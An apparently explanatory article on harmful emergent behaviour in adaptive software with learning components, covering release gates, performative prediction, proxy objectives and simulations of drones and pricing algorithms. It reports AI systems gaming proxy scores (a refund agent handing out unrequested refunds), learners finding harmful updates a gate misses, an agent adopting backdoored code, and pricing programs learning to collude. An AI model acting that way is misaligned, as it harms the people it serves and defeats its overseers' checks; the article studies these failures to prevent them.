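# Emergent harmful behaviour in the learning components of adaptive software: how it arises, and how it is detected and prevented

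## What harmful emergent behaviour in adaptive software is

Adaptive software changes its own behaviour or structure while it runs, in response to its surroundings or its own state. A simple example is a cloud service that rents extra servers when traffic rises. Much of this software now contains a learning component, a part whose behaviour comes from data or experience rather than hand-written rules. Harmful emergent behaviour is damaging behaviour that nobody specified and that arises from learning or from interactions between parts, so engineers miss it when they check the parts separately.

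*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent, a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as write text. The agent keeps a memory of past cases and the feedback each one earned. Because refunds tend to please people, the memory fills up with refunds that earned good ratings, and the agent starts to offer refunds to customers who have not asked for one. No programmer or attacker put that rule there. The rating was a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want, and the agent does very well by that score. Shao and colleagues also tested seven language models for shortcuts of this kind.

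### The adaptation loop

Researchers usually divide adaptive software into a managed system, which does the work users want done, and a managing system, which monitors and changes the managed system. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) gives the example of a cloud service whose owner wants fast responses and low bills, while the traffic, which the owner does not control, keeps changing.

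The managing system handles this with an adaptation loop. It monitors the service and its traffic and records the results in a shared store of knowledge. It analyses that record to decide whether anything needs to change and, if so, which alternative configurations are possible, such as adding two servers or five. It then plans the change by choosing the configuration that best fits the goals and working out the steps to reach it. Finally, it executes those steps, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this loop MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. IBM introduced the model, according to *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), and developers now build the same cycle into AI agents.

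*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes the purpose of the loop as coping with uncertainties and changes that are hard or impossible to deal with before the software runs. This makes adaptive software difficult to test, because its developers do not have a full list of the conditions to test against.

A learning component can sit at several points around the loop. Gheibi and colleagues, who reviewed 109 studies, found that designers mostly use learning to update the rules by which a system adapts and to manage its resources. In the cloud service, a learner might predict the coming workload for the monitor and the analyser. In other systems it discards unpromising configurations before the analyser examines them, or rewrites the scaling rules. The learner's position affects how easily its errors can be corrected. A bad workload forecast spoils one decision, and the next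 measurement may correct it, whereas a bad rule spoils every decision until it is replaced. If a learner wrongly discards a safe configuration, the analyser never examines it.

In the refund agent the learning happens in the shared knowledge. Each case adds an entry, and later decisions draw on the entries.

### Retraining, online learning and memory

Software in operation learns in roughly three ways, and they leave very different openings for a check.

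With periodic retraining, engineers collect data, train a new version of the component on the whole set, and replace the old one. The component doesn't change between replacements. With online learning, the model updates with each new piece of data from the running system, so engineers have no natural pause in which to check the result.

A program that learns through stored memory saves past attempts, or lessons it has drawn from them, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when a similar task comes up. The agent's behaviour changes because this input changes, while the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same. A team that monitors only the model file will therefore miss the change.

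### Emergent, or just unexpected?

People use "emergent" loosely about software. Mogul's 2006 paper *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* gives engineers a practical definition. Complex systems often behave in ways that nobody can easily predict from the behaviour of their components, and Mogul calls the unwanted cases emergent misbehaviour. His examples include the Ethernet capture effect, in which one computer hogs a shared network, and London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed when pedestrians walked across it.

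A sceptic can reply that these are simply bugs. Gomez (2009), a student on a university course that had assigned Mogul's paper, argued this in *11/3 Reviews*. Unlike ants and drivers, who act without seeing the whole system, software's author generally does see it, so an architect who fails to predict its behaviour has just built a buggy system. A fellow student, James Tavares, added that the category would keep changing, since programmers learn to avoid the pitfalls of earlier generations.

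The computer scientist John Rushby shares much of this doubt in *On Emergent Misbehavior*. He thinks such failures are probably just unexpected, not emergent. In his view, emergence mostly reflects ignorance, as with traffic jams, which look emergent until the model includes the rule that a fast car stuck behind a slow one has to brake. He still keeps the word, because treating these failures as a separate kind may help in complicated systems. He also explains how parts that engineers have verified can still fail together.

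One route is a missing requirement. Engineers verify properties P, Q and R, but the system fails on S, which nobody wrote down, perhaps because S makes no sense for a single part, just as "avoid collisions" makes no sense for a brake alone. The refund agent is an example, because nobody had specified that it should not give money away unasked. The other route is a missing interaction. Engineers prove that components A and B together deliver P, and that A and C together deliver Q. Then C disturbs the exchange between A and B, and P fails although A and B are both working correctly.

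Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the idea a formula. Let F be a specification that comes out true or false, let π₁ to πₙ be the behaviours of the individual parts, and let π be the behaviour of the whole. A property is emergent when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

Evaluating a whole system can give a different result from checking that every part passes. Two delivery robots can each have a faultless route through the same doorway and still block each other. Altmann and colleagues trace this difference to how designers specify the components. The designers have a global intention, F*, but cannot give it to each component directly, so they write local specifications that approximate it. A system can then satisfy all the local specifications and still violate F*.

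This also covers the refund agent, even though it acts alone, because Altmann and colleagues allow the environment to count as another part. Here the environment is the customers, the local specification is high ratings, and F* is what the shop actually wants. The agent's refunds change the ratings, and the ratings change what it does next. The strength of this feedback loop determines whether the habit levels off or keeps growing. Such loops can also run through paths nobody mapped. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, use the term "hidden channel" for an indirect flow of information that the sender is unaware of and the designers left out of their model, for example when one machine alters its physical surroundings and another senses the change.

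The formula compares a system with its parts at a single moment, but learning takes time. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) define emergent behaviour risk as the risk from novel behaviour that a system acquires after deployment, through continual learning or self-organisation. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and picked up racist behaviour and conspiracy theories within twenty-four hours. They also expect some effects to appear only when enough systems interact, as with self-driving cars once they make up most of the traffic.

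Tan and colleagues exclude systems that engineers continuously retrain, and class them with systems trained on fixed data. That distinction is hard to defend here, because if a new version learns from records that the old version's decisions shaped, it can drift the same way as an online learner, though in larger, less frequent steps.

None of these definitions covers harm in much detail. The usual reference on harm is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defines an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that can result from poor design of an AI system. It sorts accidents by where things went wrong, using an imaginary cleaning robot as an example. The designers may have written the wrong objective, so that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision. They may have the right objective but be unable to evaluate it often enough, since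 the robot cannot ask about every stray object before throwing it out. Or the learning itself may go wrong, as when the robot experiments by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. "Accident" is a broader term than emergent behaviour because it also includes plain implementation errors in machine learning.

### A working test

Putting these pieces together, a behaviour counts as harmful emergent behaviour when all of the following hold:

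1. Nobody specified it, whether programmer, operator or attacker.
2. It arises from learning or interaction, so that checking the parts separately does not reveal it.
3. It damages users or third parties.

"Users" has to include the organisation that runs the software. Otherwise the refund agent's behaviour would not count as harmful, because it pleases the customers and only the shop loses money.

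The condition about specification concerns what people chose, whether or not they can explain the behaviour afterwards. Behaviour therefore doesn't stop being emergent once someone understands it. The refund habit is easy to explain once seen, but it is still a rule that nobody chose. Gomez's objection is also much weaker for learning components, because he assumed an author with a view of the whole, and the refund rule has no author.

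An ordinary bug can do unintended damage without counting as harmful emergent behaviour. If a programmer types a minus for a plus and the cloud service drops servers when traffic rises, the fault sits in one hand-written part, and testing that part will find it. A bug in code that feeds a learner can produce behaviour that does count. For example, if the software files each rating under the wrong conversation, the resulting behaviour is learned. It may also be hard to notice, since deep learning systems, as Tan and colleagues warn, often fail silently and carry on despite implementation errors.

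A planted attack is not emergent, because the attacker specified the result. In data poisoning, for instance, someone tampers with the training data so that particular inputs will later trigger the behaviour they want. Some cases are mixed, such as the agent Shao and colleagues describe, which extends its own toolset with useful-looking code from a public repository and so acquires a backdoor that leaks data. The backdoor is an attack, but the agent's habit of adopting unvetted code is emergent if the agent picked it up from experience. The chatbot Tay is also a mixed case. To the extent that users set out to teach it racist lines, they specified part of what it learned, though hardly what it would then say to everybody else.

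Misuse also fails the test. Tan and colleagues mention a driver who treats a semi-autonomous car as fully autonomous and leaves the driver's seat while it is moving. This is dangerous even if the car works exactly as designed. An accepted trade-off fails because somebody chose it. For example, an owner who sets a tight budget for the cloud service accepts slow pages at peak hours. If a shop discovers the refunds nobody asked for and decides to accept them, they become a trade-off from then on.

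Ordinary prediction error is the hardest to distinguish from harmful emergent behaviour, since it can also come from learning. Tan and colleagues cite a property company whose automated system went on to buy more than 6,000 houses after its price forecasts had gone wrong during the COVID-19 pandemic, with losses of over 420 million dollars. Anyone who compared the forecasts with actual prices could have found the fault in the forecasting component alone, so this is a prediction error that the rest of the system failed to contain. It would have been harmful emergent behaviour if the company's own purchases had pushed up the prices from which the forecaster then learned. The boundary is not sharp, because it depends on how thorough a check of the individual components one assumes.

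### How an accurate component can cause harm

A component with low error can still be unsafe. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the ways in which a component's output can push a whole system into a dangerous state. It defines four modes, one for each combination of whether the component's performance was expected and whether its output was accurate. Performance is expected if it is at least as good as engineers saw during validation on the inputs that the requirements cover. Unexpected performance is output or behaviour that nobody anticipated and that validation did not reveal. Output is accurate if it is close enough to a reference value, which is the true answer where one exists and otherwise the best value under the objective that the component learned to optimise.

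| Mode | What the component does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | Measures the distance to a lane marking correctly, but the marking is an old one that roadworks have made invalid | The car leaves its proper lane |
| Expected with error | Places the lane boundary farther away than it is, because of sensor errors | A correction meant to hold the lane takes the car out of it |
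| Unexpected and accurate | Banks an unmanned aircraft to the left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded | The oncoming pilot banks right, as the rules of the air require, and the two may collide |
| Unexpected with error | Misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background | The vehicle does not brake |

The aircraft's controller learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps those that earn reward. Banking left earned reward because it is a legitimate way to avoid many collisions. But when another aircraft appears head-on at short range, both are supposed to bank right, so a left turn takes the aircraft into the other's path. The left turn was still correct under the controller's objective, so more training on the same reward would only make the controller turn left more reliably.

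This can happen because engineers measure accuracy against the component's reference value, but safety against the state of the whole system. Suppose they count a distance estimate as accurate when it is within 30 centimetres of the reference value, but the car has only 20 centimetres to spare. An estimate that is off by 25 centimetres then counts as accurate but is unsafe. On an empty road, even an inaccurate estimate may hurt nobody.

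The refund agent is the same kind of case as the aircraft. Its refunds are close to optimal for the rating it works from, but nobody anticipated them and they cost the shop money. If the agent were tested on customer ratings, its score would rise as the problem got worse.

Smith and colleagues call all unexpected performance emergent, which is broader than the test above. Under that test, the missed pedestrian is a prediction error if a decent trial of the detector alone would have exposed it. They suspect that the unexpected modes arise because operating data differ from the training data and validation was too thin. They think prevention may handle much of the expected kind, while the unexpected kind will depend more on detection and recovery while the system runs. They argue from examples and give no figures on how often each mode occurs. Their scheme also covers only one component at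 a time, and they acknowledge that a component's contribution often depends on the others around it and that they have not analysed those interactions.

### "Before deployment" comes round again

Engineers of conventional learning components train, validate and calibrate a model repeatedly until they are satisfied, then deploy it. The last round of validation defines the component's "expected performance". If the component keeps learning, those validation results start to become outdated as soon as the software goes live.

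Shao and colleagues write the process down for self-evolving agents, which update their own weights, memory, tools or workflow from experience. Let θᵢ stand for all four of these when the agent takes on task i. The agent works through the task, leaving a record of situations and actions τᵢ, and receives feedback rᵢ. An update function f then produces the next version:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Tests before launch give evidence about the initial version, θ₀, but customers soon use θ₁, θ₂ and later versions. An agent that stores a new memory entry after each of 500 conversations in a day puts 500 new versions into service that day, though most teams would not count any of them as a release. For adaptive software, "before deployment" therefore has to mean before each update takes effect. The checks that an update must pass at that point form its release gate.

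The checks needed in a release gate depend on how the software learns. A team that retrains once a month can run its full test suite each time and have people read the results. An online learner updates too often for that, so its engineers need a fast automatic check, or they have to hold updates back and release them in batches. For an agent with a memory, the gate has to cover the stored entries together with the model that reads them. The gate also needs a fixed version to compare against. If the shop compares each day's agent only with the previous day's, a slow rise in unrequested refunds may never look large enough to block an update.

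## Theory: why learning in a running system is hard to predict

A release gate is useful only if checks made before an update predict how the software will behave afterwards. Theory gives four reasons why this is hard: the software changes the data it later learns from, the score it optimizes only approximates the goal, a finite number of tests can miss rare failures, and components affect one another.

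### Feedback

Suppose a walk-in clinic posts its predicted waiting time online. When the predicted wait is long, people stay away and the queue shrinks. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In another of their examples, a bank expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely.

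Standard machine-learning theory assumes a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that appears once engineers deploy a model with parameters θ. Retraining means collecting data under the current model θₜ and choosing the parameters that fit those data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or prediction error, on a data point z. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. Whether retraining gets there depends on three numbers:

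- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most εd.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss, so it measures how firmly the data pull the model towards one best answer.

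Perdomo and colleagues prove that a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, people react to the model weakly enough that each correction removes more error than it causes. The factor is then below one, and repeated retraining converges on a single stable model.

In an example with invented numbers, the true wait at a clinic, in minutes, is 100 − 1.2 × the predicted wait. The clinic starts by predicting 40 minutes.

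| Retraining round | Latest data only | Average of old prediction and new data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 46 |
| 2 | 37.6 | 45.4 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 34.1 | 45.5 |

With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so ε has to stay below 1, and here it is 1.2. The only stable prediction is 100/2.2, or about 45.5 minutes. Each retraining on the latest data moves the prediction to the other side of that value and 20% farther away. In a real clinic the swings would eventually stop growing, because waits can't be negative, but they would not die out. (The next section describes a drone simulation that also oscillates.) Averaging the old prediction with the retrained one multiplies the error by −0.1 each round, so only 1% of it is left after two rounds.

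But averaging does not always work. It would fail here if each extra predicted minute cut the true wait by more than three minutes. It also fails when feedback is strongly self-reinforcing. For example, if each extra predicted minute added 1.2 minutes to the true wait, averaging would slow the runaway growth but not stop it.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) analyses the general form of this example, in which the outcome is a fixed signal plus b times the prediction. Engineers can add a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, and retraining then converges only if |b| < 1 + δ. At the clinic b is −1.2, so a penalty of 0.5 is enough. However, the penalty biases the prediction, which settles at about 37 minutes while patients wait almost 56. Hardt also shows how to correct this bias by calculating b from three successive models. In the diverging column of the table, the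 prediction first rises by 12 and then falls by 14.4, so b is −14.4/12, or −1.2. The clinic could therefore calculate the stable prediction after two retrainings, without waiting for convergence. This works only if the response is linear and stays the same over time. If patients' habits change between rounds, the ratio also reflects that change and no longer isolates b.

Strong positive feedback can be harmless where only a ranking matters, as on a video site. Hardt proves that the model's ranking converges to the ranking by underlying quality, however strong the feedback, if engineers rescale the model to a fixed size after every round and the feedback acts equally on every item.

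The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends most heavily on the response being gradual, which a finite ε expresses. Many real decisions use a cut-off, where the response jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Data from Wisconsin show a jump in actual graduation at that threshold. In the simplest such case, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so no stable prediction exists and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever.

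Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by retraining on all past data, keeping every model, and picking one at random for each prediction. They prove, without any assumption about how people respond, that this mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. The proof needs a suitable loss function and many rounds. It covers only averages, so individual rounds can still go badly.

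Finding one stable model is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ is even slightly above one, the general problem is as hard as computing Nash equilibria in games, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model. The clinic avoids this difficulty because it predicts a single number, whereas real models have many interacting parameters. Reusing old data helps a little. In a related framework with a different measure of sensitivity, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on the average of the last two data sets raises the threshold for guaranteed convergence from 1 to about 1.155.

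These results assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, except for Farina and Perdomo's, which extends to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) also drop the assumption. They let the response depend on the population's current state, for instance because some groups learn about a new classifier sooner than others, and still find conditions under which retraining converges. To use any of these conditions, an engineer has to estimate how strongly people respond, which a test on stored data cannot measure.

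### Proxy objectives

A stable model fits the data it helps to create, which does not make it a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they produce never challenge them. The survey also splits a new model's loss after deployment into two parts. If φ is the current model and θ its replacement, then

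loss of θ after deployment = loss of θ on current data + change in that loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ)

Learning lowers the first part. The second part falls if the model pushes people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

A biased coin in Perdomo and colleagues' paper shows how steering outcomes can lower a model's error. With numbers chosen here for convenience, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the model's prediction exceeds 50%. If the model predicts 75%, the chance is exactly 75%, so retraining leaves the model unchanged. But a model that predicts 83% has a lower squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, because it pushes the true chance up to 77% and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Ordinary retraining would not find this exaggerated model, but a team that tried several versions live and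 kept the one with the lowest error would. At the bank, the same procedure could favour inflated risk scores that push customers into default.

The team in this example gets the accurate predictions it asked for, but it presumably wants fewer defaults. Khorsandi and colleagues quote the usual statement of this problem, Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Their examples include hospitals that change patient care to improve their performance figures. The law is informal, but simple mathematics shows when it holds.

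A stronger optimiser can do more harm than a weak one when the score leaves something out. In an invented example for the refund agent, each extra euro of unrequested refund per conversation raises the rating by one point, and the shop gains 4r − r² euros from a refund of r euros. The first term is customer goodwill and the second is the cost, which rises faster as customers learn to expect money. The shop gains 4 euros at r = 2, gains nothing at r = 4 and loses 5 euros at r = 5, while the rating keeps rising. A weak optimiser that stops at r = 2 gives the shop its largest gain, but a stronger one with the same score can raise refunds until the shop loses money.

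In general, raising the score helps until the next point does more harm, which the score omits, than good. This reversal happens only if the component's actions affect the omitted harm, the harm eventually grows faster than the benefit, and the component is powerful enough to push the score that far. If the shop caps refunds at 2 euros, the score is still wrong, but the agent cannot exploit the error very far.

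A score can also mislead because it contains random error, even if it omits nothing. Suppose engineers generate many candidate updates and keep the one with the highest score, where the score is the true value plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected true value of a candidate with score s is

s × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error)

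When the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. Engineers who select more strictly still get better updates on average, but the improvement is smaller than it appears from the scores.

The result changes if large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a fault in the scoring and gets a huge score while doing harm. If engineers pick the highest-scoring of ten candidates, the chance that the ten include such an exploit is about 1%. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 an exploit is almost certain. As engineers score more candidates, the chosen update first improves and then gets worse, even though the scoring stays the same. A bell curve is therefore a strong assumption about scoring errors, particularly if the learner can search for the errors itself.

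### What clean tests establish

Engineers could instead test for harm directly and count failures. Suppose a component has a fixed probability p of failing in each trial. It passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can claim only that the failure rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A service that handles 100,000 conversations a day could still have nearly 100 failures daily. A single failure in the 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%. To claim a rate below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure.

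This bound assumes that the tests are independent, which is often its weakest assumption. If a team writes 30 scenarios and has a language model rephrase each of them 100 times, it has 3,000 test conversations, but the variants of one scenario may all pass or fail together. In the worst case the team has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. The bound also assumes that the tests detect every failure and represent the conditions of use. *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Dusparic, 2021) distinguishes known unknowns, which a system has not met but has some means of handling, from unknown unknowns, which neither the system nor its designers foresaw. Nobody can deliberately include unknown unknowns in a test set.

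For adaptive software, the most important assumption is that p stays fixed. An update can change p, so the old bound no longer applies unless engineers can show that the relevant behaviour has stayed the same. Running the new version on recorded data can't fully replace new trials because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, data collected under one model generally provide no information about how another will perform once people respond to it. If an agent stores 500 memory entries a day and each creates a new version that needs 3,000 new trials, it would need 1.5 million trials daily. Shields, covered in a later section, provide guarantees based on a model of the system instead of a count of trials.

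Small chances of error at the gate also add up. Suppose a gate stops 99% of harmful updates, so that each one has an independent 1% chance of slipping through. Over 50 harmful updates, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If one update in 100 is harmful, it takes 5,000 updates on average to produce 50 harmful ones. A team that retrains monthly would need more than 400 years to make 5,000 updates, while the agent that adds 500 memory entries a day would need ten days.

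The 39% figure assumes that the gate's errors are independent. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the chance lies between 1% and 50%. It is 1% if all the harmful updates share the same flaw and the gate either detects it in all of them or in none, but then all 50 get through if the gate misses it. The gate's 1% miss rate can also rise over time. If the learner is rewarded for updates that pass, the gate becomes another proxy objective, and the learner may find the harmful updates that the gate misses.

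### Combinations of parts

Feedback loops have a counterpart to Rushby's missing interaction, in which verified parts fail together. Hardt's analysis covers several predictions that influence one another. Their strengths of influence form a matrix B, in which each entry measures how much one prediction affects one outcome. Retraining converges from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of B, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below one, so checking each strength separately is not enough to establish convergence.

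In an invented example, two companies buy houses based on price forecasts, and an extra 10,000 dollars in either company's forecast raises the market price by 6,000 dollars because that company bids more. If only one company retrains while the other keeps its forecast fixed, an initial increase of 10,000 dollars in its forecast shrinks to 6,000 and then 3,600 in the following rounds, and its forecasts settle. Each company could test its own forecaster this way and find it stable. But if both retrain on the same market, their effects add. When both forecasts start 10,000 dollars higher, the next price is 12,000 dollars higher and the one after that 14,400 higher, so the increase grows by a factor of 1.2 each round (the spectral radius).

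The companies would be safe together if each had an influence below 0.5. A test of one forecaster can therefore support a claim about the pair, but only if it measures that forecaster's influence on the market and somebody knows who else is trading there. Farina and Perdomo's mixture result extends to several learners and does not require their influence to be weak. It guarantees that no learner could have lowered its own loss by switching to one fixed model, but the learners could still jointly raise house prices.

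The number of possible combinations also makes these systems hard to predict. Ten components with two versions each can form 1,024 systems, and an update to one component can invalidate checks on every system that contains it. *Viable Algorithmic Options for Creating and Adapting Emergent Software Systems* (Wareham and de Haan, 2022) studies software that assembles itself from a library of components and keeps swapping them to improve a reward such as running time. "Emergent" here refers to the self-assembly and doesn't imply harm. Engineers have built a web server this way from 30 components.

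If there are no restrictions on the components, no algorithm can always find the combination with the best reward among those that meet a list of requirements, however much time it has. Wareham and de Haan prove this by putting an arbitrary program inside a component, followed by an instruction to give the correct output. The component meets its requirement only if the program eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

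Wareham and de Haan next require every candidate system to run quickly, which rules out programs that never finish. Checking a single candidate is then easy, but finding a good one is still NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to choose k points in a network so that every other point is next to a chosen one. It translates this problem into software assembly by turning each slot in the software into a choice of point and each requirement into a point to cover. Adaptation is also hard, even though it starts from a working system, at least when the reward is for using few components or little code. Under standard assumptions, it doesn't help to allow a few wrong answers or to accept a result within a constant factor of the best.

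These are worst-case results. The problem is easy when few components can fill each slot and the whole system has few components, because the software can then try every combination. No single limit is enough. With two candidates per slot, at most two further slots per component and a depth of three, Wareham and de Haan's upper bound on the number of systems is 3⁸, or 6,561. At a depth of five, it is 3³², or almost two quadrillion. The existing web server also avoids repeated searches by first listing all working combinations and later picking from the list. This works as long as the list is short and the library doesn't change, but a component that learns online changes the library with every update.

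None of this proves that self-assembling software will do harm. A program that stops searching for the best combination and keeps a slower one that passed its checks is inefficient but no less safe. The danger is in how the program behaves on inputs the checks don't cover, because each requirement in this model only pairs one input with its correct output. In one of Wareham and de Haan's examples, 68 combinations of components fit together, but only eight meet all five requirements, which cover at most five of the 32 possible inputs. The component in one slot never runs on the inputs that are checked, so all four components that fit there pass, although they behave differently on other inputs.

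## Simulations of small learning components

In *Online ML Self-adaptation in Face of Traps*, Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues (2023) ran by accident into oscillations similar to those deliberately built into the clinic example. They were simulating a farm where drones hover over a field to scare birds away from the crops, and they wanted machine learning to improve the drones' charging schedule.

### Drones that share a charger

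The farm has one charger with fewer slots than there are drones, so a drone must ask for a slot well before its battery runs out. Two learning components help it decide when. The waiting-time estimator predicts how long the drone will queue, and the battery estimator predicts how much charge it will have left after a given time. The drone then follows a fixed rule:

1. Add the predicted wait to the flight time to the charger.
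2. Predict the battery level after that total time.
3. Join the queue if the predicted level is below a safety threshold.

A drone waiting for a charging slot keeps guarding the field until one is about to become free. Töpfer and colleagues judged the system by the crop damage and by the number of drones whose batteries lasted until the end of the simulation.

At first there are no waiting times to learn from, so the simulation uses a constant guess instead of the estimator. The researchers run the simulation, record the actual waits and train a neural network on them. They then run the simulation with the network instead of the constant guess, train the network further on the new records, and repeat these two steps several times.

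Suppose the network predicts short waits. The drones join the queue late, with little charge left, so each one takes a long time to charge and the drones behind it wait longer than predicted. The network learns from these records and predicts long waits in the next round, so the drones join early, with fuller batteries. They charge quickly, so the new records show short waits and the network goes back to predicting them. Predictions of short waits leave more drones with empty batteries, while predictions of long waits keep drones at the charger when they could be guarding crops.

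The researchers tested the network's accuracy on a random share of the recorded data, so they could not see how its new predictions would change the queue. Their remedy was to train on data from several past rounds, which in their experience prevents the oscillation. Like averaging at the clinic, this weakens the response to the latest data. They also suspect that using a neural network made the oscillation worse, because neural networks tend to forget old data when they train on new data. They don't report how large the swings were or how many rounds are enough.

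The battery estimator did not oscillate, because predicting a battery's level doesn't change how fast it drains. But some of its training records came from drones that had charged in the meantime, so it learned to predict the level with possible charging included. The rule required the level without charging, and the predictions became much better once the researchers removed those records.

### Why better predictions did not always help

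Always guessing about 35 steps worked as well as the neural network that estimated waiting times, for both the crops and the drones. Töpfer and colleagues saw similar results in several versions of the simulation, including some with different numbers of drones. The network had looked useful at first because they compared it with only two constant guesses, 0 and 100 steps, and on each measure it did about as well as the better of the two. They found the 35-step result when they tried many other constants.

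One reason is that the rule turns each prediction into a yes-or-no decision. In an invented example, a drone has 50% of its charge left, loses one percentage point per step, needs five steps to reach the charger and has a safety threshold of 20%. It joins the queue if the predicted wait is more than 25 steps. Suppose the estimator predicts 20 steps when the true wait is 5, and later predicts 26 when the true wait is 24. The first error raises the average error far more, but only the second changes the drone's decision.

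The researchers add that the outcome depends not only on the estimator but also on a long series of decisions and on the state of the other drones. Even a perfect forecast would not increase the number of charging slots. When they changed one of the network's internal functions, the whole system performed better, although the prediction error did not necessarily fall.

Prediction did help in their other scenario, where the drones have to choose between guarding the field now and charging for later. The battery level below which a drone goes to charge is

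threshold = b + c × birds now + f × birds predicted

The prediction is made 150 minutes ahead. Setting f to zero gives a baseline without prediction. A search for the best settings of each version gave damage rates of 34.7% for the baseline and 25.6% with bird prediction, a reduction of about a quarter. The prediction version had some advantage because it had one more setting to tune, but several of its settings gave lower damage rates than the best baseline.

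The forecast is useful here because the simulated birds follow the same daily pattern whatever the drones do, with peaks at about 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. Real birds might learn to come while the drones are charging, and then the feedback would return.

A release gate for such a system therefore has to measure crop damage and surviving drones as well as prediction error. It should also compare the learning component with a well-tuned constant, because a weak baseline can make a useless component look good.

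### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

The drones' single owner wants them to coordinate, but when competing shops' software coordinates on price, buyers pay more. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products and let learning programs set their prices. In each period, each program chooses one of 15 prices, based only on the two prices from the previous period. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in that period by changing its own price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

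The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for charging price a after the pair of prices s. With 225 possible pairs and 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × best Q in the next situation]

Here π is the profit just earned, α is the learning rate (0.15 in the main experiment) and δ is the weight on the future (0.95). If the old value is 5, the profit is 0.30 and the best value in the next situation is 5.2, the term in brackets equals 5.24 and the entry rises to about 5.04. The programs choose prices at random at first and experiment less over time. They have no model of demand, cannot communicate, and are not instructed to collude.

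The researchers measure the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0% when firms earn competitive profits and 100% when they earn monopoly profits. Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation, Δ was between 70% and 90%. It averaged 85% over the 1,000 runs of the main experiment. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

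A simulation also lets researchers remove a suspected cause and run the same market again. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight on future profits to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid could by itself produce a gain of about 12%. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains. High prices in this market therefore depend on programs that remember the last prices and give weight to later profits.

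To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for one period. The rival cut its price in the next period, from 1.78 to about 1.54 in a typical case, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money overall. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is what economists mean by collusion in the strict sense.

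### Do the programs really punish each other?

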